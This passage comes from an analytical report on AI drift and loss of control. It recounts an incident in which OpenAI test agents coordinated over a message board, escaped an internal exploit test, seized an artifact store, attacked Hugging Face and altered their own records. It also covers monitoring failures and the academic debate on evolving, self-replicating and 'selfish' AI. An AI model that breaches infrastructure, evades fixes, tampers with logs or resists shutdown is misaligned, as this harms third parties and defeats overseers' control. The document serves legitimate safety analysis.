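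Selection played no visible part in the spread of the behaviour. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, but nothing suggests that it chose them for what earlier agents had done on the board, and no agent copied itself. In the terms of the Price equation, the covariance was close to zero and the behaviour spread through changes within agents. Selection would have worked against some of the behaviour, since an agent that ruins its own run to help others is unlikely to be copied. The behaviour more likely came from training. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and believes the improvised messaging began as a generalisation from this.

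The board also spread a mistaken belief that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags, which PHASEONE10841 had stated as fact to its successor. An agent could test this only by submitting an answer, which ended its run, so the error was hard to correct even with hundreds of agents working on the problem. If the agents had known how OpenAI scored the test, they could have submitted the flags they had and probably would have had little reason to attack anyone.

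Nearly all these agents ran on one model and faced similar tasks in the same week, so the case is weak evidence of how a more varied population would behave. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, but OpenAI made that model too and probably trained it in a similar way.

The incident is weak evidence for step 1, the claim that systems change after release. The main model was not a released product, and the agents lacked safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. OpenAI designed this test and has an interest in the result, though a clear instruction to stay within bounds would plausibly help. Even rare behaviour could matter in a population of millions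 of agents, because a single agent can start a message board.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
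| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made Artifactory crash | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
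| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity in Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the runs and, on 20 July, linked them to the attack |

Monitoring the agents' reasoning might have given an earlier and clearer warning. OpenAI already used AI systems to check the reasoning of some of its agents for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly those that helped its staff to write code. It has since introduced a monitoring system that it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight, but it is believable because the agents wrote openly about their plans.

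An earlier alert would not necessarily have stopped the attack. On 27 June the responders identified the right test and the message board but let the run continue. In early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the board's significance either. OpenAI has therefore changed the rule as well as the software, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

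The incident only partly supports step 5, the claim that a large number of agents cannot be corrected. Correcting the agents one at a time would have been hopeless, but OpenAI could switch off the whole test. It began to stop the active runs on 19 July, within six hours of the alert, and had blocked new ones by the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages.

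Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI failed mainly because it lacked information. Its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to them until nine days later. If the theft of private data and credentials counts as serious harm, OpenAI had lost control in the sense used here, even though its off switch worked throughout.

The large number of agents probably made repairs less effective. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to take over Artifactory and restricted the requests they could send. Within a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by another route. A single agent might have missed the remaining weakness, but thousands were searching at once, and only one had to find it and tell the rest.

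### The independence of the inquiry

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions they had to answer did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers also could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test what it would have done without the board or with a solvable task.

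The researchers had far too much material to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made errors that took the researchers some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. One summary described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled its investigators. The attacking agents had also tampered with small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so some alterations may have escaped notice.

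By OpenAI's estimate, the first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After the researchers pointed out the gap, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. The researchers then traced 93 of 100 random messages from the board to the exact actions that had produced them. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The figure of 1,200 participants is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers depends more on which actions the AI model classified as part of the attack.

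Some readers objected to calling this inquiry independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed the questions and kept the right to remove any non-public information. It could also decline to invite the same researchers next time. The METR researchers answer part of this objection in their report. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they point out in the report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

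That acknowledgement gives readers more reason to distrust the report's tone than its facts, many of which are damaging to OpenAI. The restrictions on scope and numbers matter more. For example, OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had launched, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them joined the board or estimate how many might join in a larger population.

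## Whether humans keep control over which machines are copied

In July 2026 OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, and none of them copied itself, so OpenAI's launches limited how many agents could join the attack on Hugging Face. In step 3 of the argument, that limit no longer applies. If machines, or the environment they run in, determine which machines multiply, a population can keep growing after its owners want it to stop. Selection can then act on any trait that helps a machine multiply.

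### Evolvable AI

The fullest statement of this worry is *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in April 2026 in the American journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It was written by Viktor Müller, a biologist who studies how viruses evolve; Luc Steels, who founded the AI laboratory at a Brussels university; and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

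Such evolution needs copying, heredity, variation and selection. Ordinary software agents could meet all four conditions. Copying and heredity occur when a program launches a new agent and gives it the memory files of an old one. Variation occurs when the new agent rewrites some of its tools, and selection occurs when the program launches more copies of the agents whose tools work best.

None of this requires great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and his co-authors therefore think that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it equals human intelligence.

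They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. Engineers have worked this way since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. In the ecosystem scenario, the environment determines what is copied. Tierra is an example, because Thomas Ray did not choose which of its programs survived, although he kept them all inside a simulated computer.

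The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is a disputed case. Müller and his co-authors see such methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people chose the programming tests that largely determined which agents had offspring. He seems to be right. The agents wrote the changes to their own code, but people can control breeding without designing the mutations, as dog breeders do.

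### Why machine evolution could be fast

An agent's copies can inherit everything it has learned if the software also copies its memory files, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strength he gained at the forge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this inheritance of learned traits as one reason to expect AI to evolve quickly. Another is that AI systems can improve themselves by design, without relying on chance mutations.

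Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors expect something similar of language models, which could predict what they need to replicate and survive, then find existing code that provides it.

These advantages speed up the search for better variants, but selection also takes time. If an agent's success becomes clear only after a month of work, selection can act about twelve times a year, however quickly the agents rewrite themselves. Abilities that succeed or fail within seconds would evolve fastest, and an agent's ability to copy itself onto another computer may be one of them.

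### Domesticated and feral machines

Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had already made the main case against this worry in 2025. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would favour AI over humans. Their paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems may well meet these conditions, but wolves and spaniels both meet them, so they are a poor guide to the kind of creature that results.

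To separate such cases, Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of this space is a way for a population to be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. For AI, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for weights, often loose for what an agent has learned |
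| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | Also from unrelated systems |
| Source of variation | Chance | Mostly deliberate design |
| What gets copied | Whatever survives and reproduces | Whatever developers and customers prefer |

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if its lineage has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeders have made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, although the dogs were competing to reproduce all along. AI is still domesticated by this test, since GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers decided to build a successor, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

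Domesticated machines can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI for lethality while fully controlling its reproduction. They claim that domesticated machines will tend to have the traits their selectors want, and that selectors rarely want selfishness or dominance.

Müller and his co-authors say that borrowing speeds up evolution, while Boudry and Friederich argue that it mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Both can be right, because borrowing can spread a behaviour quickly even as selection accounts for less of the spread. The objection about mixed descent therefore works only against the evolutionary version of the argument.

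People who control copying may still not get the machines they want. In the earlier example, the operator of the thousand agents controls all the copying, and so is a breeder by Boudry and Friederich's test. Yet half the agents soon ignore stop instructions. Darwin described something similar as unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without intending the change.

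Boudry and Friederich accept that competition among companies can have results nobody intended. They expect customers, regulators and courts to push companies towards safety, as they did in aviation, where a crash can ruin an airline. But crashes are public, whereas an operator who rarely needs to stop an agent could unknowingly breed disobedient ones for months, noticing only that they complete more tasks.

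### Many breeders

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence what survives. A company might select for docility, but a platform using its model might then select for whatever keeps users online, and a criminal might select for whatever gets past a filter.

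Boudry replies that domestication usually had no central plan, as when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops. Having many breeders who want different things may also make it less likely that all machines evolve towards the same dangerous type. He accepts that some breeders will do harm, as cigarette makers did, but attributes that harm to people's intentions rather than to blind evolution.

The argument that humans still choose which machines are copied is a fair reply to the claim that open-weight models have already gone feral. It is a weaker reply to concerns about loss of control, because people can choose which machines to copy without being able to stop the copying. If 10,000 people each breed their own version of an agent, each owner can switch off their own version, but nobody can recall them all.

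Müller and his co-authors also doubt that domesticated animals are a good model for AI. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for bigger ears, and neither trait helps them escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades until they far outplay every human, yet they are no harder to control.

The chess example shows that skill alone is not enough for a machine to escape human control, but a chess program can only choose moves. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent and to collaborate, and these traits matter much more for control than skill at chess. Whether humans keep control therefore depends on which traits developers select for, and many developers now want agents that keep working without supervision and get around obstacles.

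### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter, which the journal published in the summer of 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* on his website.

Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model passes all of 30,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 10,000 attempts. A million copies that each face the tested situation once a day could still fail about 100 times a day in total.

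Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs for thousands of years by looks and behaviour, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a developer's mistake is present in every copy of the model, whereas a breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog. *The Selfish Machine?* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous because breeders could not see what they were selecting. Müller and colleagues go too far in calling purely outward testing inevitable, because researchers have traced broad misalignment to a few patterns of activity inside models and removed it.

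Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or emerged in training, gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. He also claims that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on whether or how much it is copied later. This claim can be assessed without settling whether a machine can want anything.

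This seems wrong for any developer who uses tests to decide which versions to keep. A version that behaves well only during tests is more likely to be kept than one that misbehaves openly. Programs in Avida survived this way without any intentions. Boudry is right that AI companies retrain models when they notice deception, but this doesn't select against the deception they miss.

He and Friederich argue more convincingly that for deception to evolve gradually, slightly more deceptive versions would have to outcompete the others many times in a row, without designers ever reacting. Companies release only a few major models a year, so there are few rounds of selection in which this could happen. Gradual evolution of deception is more plausible among agents that copy their memories every day.

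Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it could still lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that an evolved replicator is far more dangerous than a new one. The virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been selected for transmission in wild animals over a very long time, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI throughout its history.

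Boudry was attacking a phrase in the original paper, which had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Müller and colleagues now say they instead meant that people knew all conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all the routes, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to list. If he is right, their comparison is weaker, but a leak is also harder to prevent.

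Neither side has much evidence about timing. Müller and colleagues call their judgement an "intuition" and recommend restraint in any forecast. A successful copy would not by itself demonstrate Darwinian evolution. The evidence would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants, as Cadotte (2026) notes in *Evolutionary AI Control*.

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to count the dangers of a new technology and ignore its benefits. He blames it for the delay of Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood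 clots than it caused.

The declaration covers only "cost-effective" measures, which partly answers this, since a measure that costs more than it saves would not qualify. But Müller and colleagues go further, writing that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome any expert considers possible. That rule would justify almost any restriction, because there is usually some expert who predicts a catastrophe. The two sides do agree on the measure most relevant here, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

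### Computer worms

Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network. In November 1988 an American student, Robert Morris, released one that slowed thousands of computers to a standstill. It checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris feared that people would block it by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven, which was far too often. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer at first doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. Restarting a computer removed it, but the computer could soon catch it again unless somebody fixed the flaw that let it in.

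Boudry considers computer viruses, apparently including worms, the closest analogue to feral AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always adapted before viruses infected every computer in the world, and neither side has won permanently. He expects the same with feral AI, which obedient AI systems would help to hunt down.

His own paper with Friederich weakens this comparison. It describes most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation. The history of worms is therefore decent evidence about copying but poor evidence about evolution. When defenders block a worm, a person usually has to write the next one, which gives them weeks or months. A feral agent might rewrite itself, and defenders would then lose that time.

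Other differences favour the defenders. Slammer was 376 bytes long, whereas the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips to run. An agent that copied its weights to each new machine would spread slowly and use enough electricity and network traffic for somebody to notice. It could instead copy only its instructions and memory, which are much smaller, and use a company's model over the internet, but then the company could close its account. An agent small enough to run on an ordinary computer has neither problem, and its chances of spreading would depend on how capable such small models become.

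The Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to stop it in the first ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. It did relatively little lasting damage because its author had not programmed it to destroy anything. Worms have gone decades without causing a catastrophe partly because of good defence and partly because of what their writers chose to do.

### Control that is not perfect

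Müller and his co-authors argue that imperfect control over AI systems will select most strongly for whatever enables a system to escape that control. Antibiotics select for resistance in the same way, by killing most bacteria but sparing the resistant ones, which then multiply.

Suppose that 10,000 feral agents triple every week, and that a weekly sweep then removes 90 per cent of them. Ten of the agents have a trick that lets 40 per cent of them survive each sweep instead of 10 per cent. The ordinary agents shrink to 0.3 times their number each week (3 × 0.1), while the agents with the trick grow by a factor of 1.2 (3 × 0.4). After six weeks only about 37 agents are left, and about 30 of them have the trick. Defenders who see only the total might reasonably think they have almost won. By week 38 there are more than 10,000 agents again, nearly all with the trick, and the sweep removes only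 60 per cent of them each week, which is too few to stop their growth.

Imperfect control can still be enough. In this example, defenders who removed more than two-thirds of each variant every week would eventually eliminate them all. When the spread was slower, removing more than one carrier in six was enough to reverse it. Similarly, people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Defenders need a margin large enough for the most evasive variant that arises, but they can't know in advance how evasive it will be.

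### Central reproduction with a shut-off

The most detailed plan for controlling reproduction comes from research on physical robots. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider machines that recombine or mutate the designs of successful parents and then build the offspring with 3D printers and robot arms. People design the process that generates these designs instead of designing each robot directly.

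Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in a few central facilities. Staff could limit the number of robots built each day, inspect each new design before construction and test each finished robot before releasing it. A "kill switch" would stop all reproduction. They also suggest using simulations to predict how the robots will evolve, though they admit this is beyond present ability. Robots could also have built-in values, such as having no wish to reproduce elsewhere. Evolution could remove those values, so the facility would have to check for them in every new robot.

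They then list ways in which evolving robots could get around this plan:

- Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the facility. Eiben and colleagues think this very unlikely, and suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control.
- Robots might stop reporting what they do. A compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, would partly solve this.
- Robots might become lovable. If people grow fond of robots with big eyes and pleasant voices, they may give them extra energy or hesitate to press the switch.

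The last of these requires no technical failure and would also apply to software, since users attached to a particular chatbot may well resist its replacement.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". The plan looks sound for physical robots, because a robot needs motors, batteries and processors that it cannot easily make. Software can be copied without making any parts, so one leaked or published copy of a model's weights is enough to defeat the plan, and thousands of people already hold copies of open-weight models. Controlling the large data centres where the biggest models run is more realistic, but it would not cover small models.

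A shut-off also does nothing about habits that spread without copying, as the pushing did among the delivery robots.

### A ban on releasing self-replicating agents

A ban on self-replicating AI would most constrain companies with a reputation and assets to lose, which also have the most capable models. It would constrain criminals less. Many countries outlaw the release of computer worms, and people still release them. Boudry supports the ban but finds it plausible that self-replicating AI will escape at some point, by accident or through a malicious release.

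Drift creates another gap in a ban on release, which applies to what a system can do on the day its maker releases it. An agent may acquire the ability to copy itself later, through a tool it writes or a program it finds, even though its maker obeyed the ban. The ban also would not cover agents that reach the internet without being released, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face.

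The law would also need to define self-replication. Cadotte describes a coding agent that may copy itself to work on a large task in parallel, with each copy inheriting the parent's notes. Many firms would want such an agent and would strongly resist a ban that covered it. Exempting it would permit copying, heredity and variation together, and leave the firm's own limits on where and how often the agent may copy itself as the only control.

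### Measurable thresholds

Two Indian health researchers accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but doubt that regulators can use it as it stands. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors look for five properties in the whole system around a model. Here is how three systems already discussed might score:

| Property | Delivery robots | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
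|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies without people | No | Yes, in isolation | No |
| Keeps and passes on changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faces selection | Among habits, not robots | Yes | No sign of it |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three has all five properties, so a rule that applied only to systems with all five would not have covered any of them. Two of them did harm, or would have done, by spreading habits without copying. The assessment is probably most useful as a warning about which properties a system still lacks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, would have all five if somebody connected it to the internet.

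Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools and model merges that pass from one version to the next. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant would carry a signature that its maker could revoke. Before release, developers would have to test whether the system still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. The rules are sensible but mostly prohibitions, and despite its title, the proposal contains no quantity that a regulator could measure.

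Cadotte, an independent researcher, proves that keeping the average number of successors per unauthorised copy below one is not enough to keep control over copying. Every unauthorised line then eventually dies out, but a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. Suppose there are 1,000 authorised agents, their number grows by 10 per cent a month, and one in a hundred makes an unauthorised copy each month. Even if good monitoring limits each unauthorised copy to half a successor on average, there will be about 52 unauthorised copies after a year and 164 after two.

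Rules that would each keep a population under control can also fail when combined. Suppose that on odd days each agent in data centre A may start two successors in data centre B, agents in B may start none, and all the older agents then shut down. On even days, A and B swap roles. Either rule applied every day would end the population within two days. If the rules alternate, a population that starts in A on an odd day can double every day. Cadotte gives a mathematical example of this kind, and another in which two lineages die out separately but grow when they interact.

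Selection can push a population of agents over a risk limit even if no agent changes. A regulator might allow an average risk of unauthorised copying of 1 per cent per agent. A population where 95 per cent of agents have a risk of 0.5 per cent and the rest have a risk of 5 per cent would pass, with an average of about 0.73 per cent. If the number of riskier agents grows by 20 per cent relative to the others in each round of copying, the average exceeds the limit after five rounds. Retesting would show the same risk for each kind of agent, so the regulator would also have to count how many there are of each.

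Cadotte's results are proofs about simplified populations, and nobody has observed these failures in deployed AI. The results still suggest that a threshold should cover the population's total growth, including new unauthorised copies, under every combination of rules that operators might use. A regulator would need accurate lineage records to apply this threshold. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own records, so developers would have to store lineage records where no agent can write to them.

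## Whether drifting machines would harm people

Some drift is harmless or even welcome, and some does damage only in combination with something else. For example, if a coding agent becomes less likely to refuse malicious requests, the change does no harm until someone makes such a request. Step 4 of the argument holds only if the new behaviour affects something people need, such as their health, savings or water supply, for long enough to do serious damage.

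Eiben and colleagues think that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do significant harm, because they have bodies and can work together, as ants and wasps do. They distinguish the risks of multiplication, maladaptation and domination. They had evolving robots in mind, but all three risks can arise without evolution.

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

Multiplication harms people when machines that are harmless individually become so numerous that they use up something people also need, as locusts do. Suppose a village well refills at 10,000 litres a day, and robots at a nearby solar farm each use 20 litres a day to wash the panels. Fifty robots take a tenth of the water. If their number doubles every month, there are 400 after three months, taking most of the water, and 800 after four, needing more than the well can supply. An inspector who tested any one robot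 would measure a drift score of zero, because each still behaves exactly as it did at release.

Drift could cause the same shortage without any new robots. If 400 robots drifted into washing the panels twice a day, they would need 16,000 litres. The Morris worm is a small, real example of multiplication. One copy used little of a computer's time, but many copies running on the same computer brought it to a standstill.

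A trait is maladaptive when it helps a machine do its task but hurts people. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that dismantle houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the extreme case, robots might injure people who get in their way. Selection can produce such traits because it keeps whatever does the task best, regardless of other consequences. The delivery robots acquired one by imitation when they learned to push through queues. The attack on Hugging Face is the closest real case, whether or not it counts as drift. The agents were looking for a way to pass a test, and the damage to another company did not affect their score.

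Machines could come to dominate people without injuring anyone. They would become better than people at making decisions, perhaps because they understand more or are steadier, and people would leave more and more decisions to them. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a parent deciding where a child may go because the parent understands the situation better.

Suppose a county lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. The system does this well for ten years, and the last person who could do the job by hand retires. The system then drifts towards keeping average journey times low, so it sends ambulances to the town first and leaves outlying farms waiting. The county can see the change, but if it switched the system off, nobody could dispatch the ambulances.

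Eiben and colleagues also regard loss of control as a harm in itself, because it reduces people's autonomy. That view is reasonable, but it cannot support step 4, because it would make every loss of control harmful by definition.

### Competition and selfish machines

Machines that drift at random would sometimes do harm and sometimes good. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would instead push them towards harm. His argument has roughly five premises:

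1. Competition leads firms and armed forces to hand over work to AI, and later decisions too.
2. The resulting AI agents differ from one another, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, so natural selection applies to them.
3. Selection favours agents that deceive people, avoid being switched off and gain power.
4. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will not protect people from these agents.
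5. The agents become more intelligent than people, who then cannot regain control.

Hendrycks expects the handover in the first premise to be gradual. A firm starts by telling its system exactly what advertisements it wants. After a year without mistakes, it asks for a whole campaign, and eventually it gives the system a bank account and the power to hire staff. For armed forces, he imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but might well accept it because they are certain to lose the war without them. The risk would look much worse if doing without the weapons only slightly raised the chance of losing.

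The second premise is easy to accept, partly because Hendrycks counts imitation as inheritance. By that standard, even the habits of the delivery robots undergo selection. But knowing that the conditions for selection are met doesn't help much in predicting what kind of machine will result.

The third premise matters most. An agent willing to break the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more, so Hendrycks concludes that it will generally do better. But this depends on how often people catch it. If breaking a rule earns the owner an extra $50 each time and discovery costs $10,000, rule-breaking is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 200. Selection could therefore favour honest or dishonest agents, and it is most likely to favour dishonest ones where nobody checks for drift.

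His argument about off switches is more convincing. Suppose a firm has two systems that do equally good work. One is easy to remove, while the other also runs the payroll and the door locks. When the firm needs to save money, it removes the first. The second survives because it is inconvenient to switch off, even though it has no goal of surviving and the firm controls all copying. A population could become harder to switch off this way without anyone noticing a dangerous act.

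Hendrycks calls traits like these "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He applies the word to many cases in which a machine takes over a person's job. Under a definition this broad, a steam drill could be selfish, so even if successful machines are selfish in this sense, they may not be dangerous. Systems that hide faults from inspectors or become hard to remove are much more worrying than systems that are only popular.

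To support the fourth premise, Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate because they expect favours in return, want a good reputation or share genes with those they help. He expects these mechanisms to work among machines but not between machines and people, because highly capable machines would gain little from our help and we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. This seems right for machines that no longer need people. Today's machines need people to make their chips and maintain their power supply, so even purely selfish ones would do badly without us.

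Hendrycks argues that it would be reckless to rely on very intelligent machines working out for themselves that harming people is wrong, as some people hope they will. He says this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the machines act on them. He thinks each of these could be true but that we shouldn't count on all three.

The drift argument does not need the fifth premise, which holds that selfish behaviour would lead to catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks mainly about machines whose copying people still control. They accept that superintelligent machines that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

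### Adaptation to conditions that suit machines

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, reaches a more extreme conclusion than Hendrycks. He argues that machines able to sustain themselves would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if their makers had given them good goals. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, sets it out in *The Control Problem*. They call the process "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material the machines are made of.

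The argument starts with machinery that runs its own mines, chip factories and repair shops. It keeps replacing worn-out parts and learning new code, and no control system can foresee all the effects of these changes. Some new parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them, so these parts will become more common. Over time, the machinery reshapes its environment to suit machines, even if nothing in it plans to, and living things die out because they need different conditions.

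Ellen's shorter account, *The convergent dynamic we missed*, uses temperature to illustrate these different needs. Chip production requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, and computers run best when very cold, but a human body would burn or freeze at those extremes. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because chip factories already operate near towns without heating them. Ellen accepts that machines could measure and control temperature, and bases the argument on countless subtler conditions that no control system would track.

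*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into nine steps, and several readers who discussed it considered the fifth decisive. It holds that keeping the machinery to its original goals requires more control than any system can have. Neither that summary nor *The Control Problem* includes a proof, so the fifth step is a conjecture until other people can check one. When a reader asked for a proof, a defender of the argument replied that people first had to spend time understanding its premises.

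Landry and Ellen have to prove that unwanted change in self-sustaining machinery always ends up growing without limit. A simple model shows how correction could prevent this. Suppose each round of repairs and updates adds one unit of unwanted change, and the change already present grows by 20 per cent. If correction then removes 30 per cent of the existing change, 84 per cent carries over from one round to the next (1.2 × 0.7), and the total levels off at 6.25 units (1/(1 − 0.84)). If correction removes only 10 per cent, 108 per cent carries over, and the total grows without limit.

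Critics doubt that drifting machines would harm people because engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates, using backups and spare capacity. One critic suggested that copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Defenders reply that these methods work for simple errors, such as a flipped bit, but not for harmful effects that nobody has thought to look for. They also point out that aircraft software does not rewrite itself, and that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight despite the company's safety procedures.

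If nobody can detect a change, nobody can correct it, so the outcome depends on whether the change promotes its own growth. Landry and Ellen make a reasonable case that some changes could do this, but not that such changes must occur or that the result must be fatal to all life.

Another critic asked why there are still cows in India, arguing that most Hindus could eat them but choose not to, so an intelligent species can forgo a benefit for many generations. Ellen answered that examples from human society leave out essential parts of the argument, which is about self-sufficient machinery. A different reader suggested that Hindus may not give up so much by following the custom, because a family with no land can own a cow and let it graze on other people's land.

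The critic also suggested that the machines could move to other planets. Ellen replied that a population of machines would not decide this together, and that those that stayed behind would be enough to destroy us. This reply is persuasive if nothing coordinates the machines, but a single system that controlled them all might be able to make them leave.

Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why it could be fast, such as that factories can reproduce hardware in days or months, but does not derive the figure. *Substrate Needs Convergence* restricts the theory to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient. No delivery fleet or group of software agents is close to self-sufficient, so drift in current systems is little evidence for or against the theory.

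### Harm without wanting anything

Boudry thinks most stories of AI domination confuse two meanings of "goal". In his view, evolved creatures have lasting drives that serve their own survival, while AI systems have narrow, programmed targets and no sense of self to protect. If nobody asks a language model for anything, he writes, it will "sit there impassively until the end of time". Following the engineer Eric Drexler, he adds that one AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a single task and then disappear, leaving no lasting individual that could have interests.

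The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, answered a similar objection by arguing that talking about an AI's motives is useful because it helps to predict the AI's behaviour. Others argue that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry objects that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

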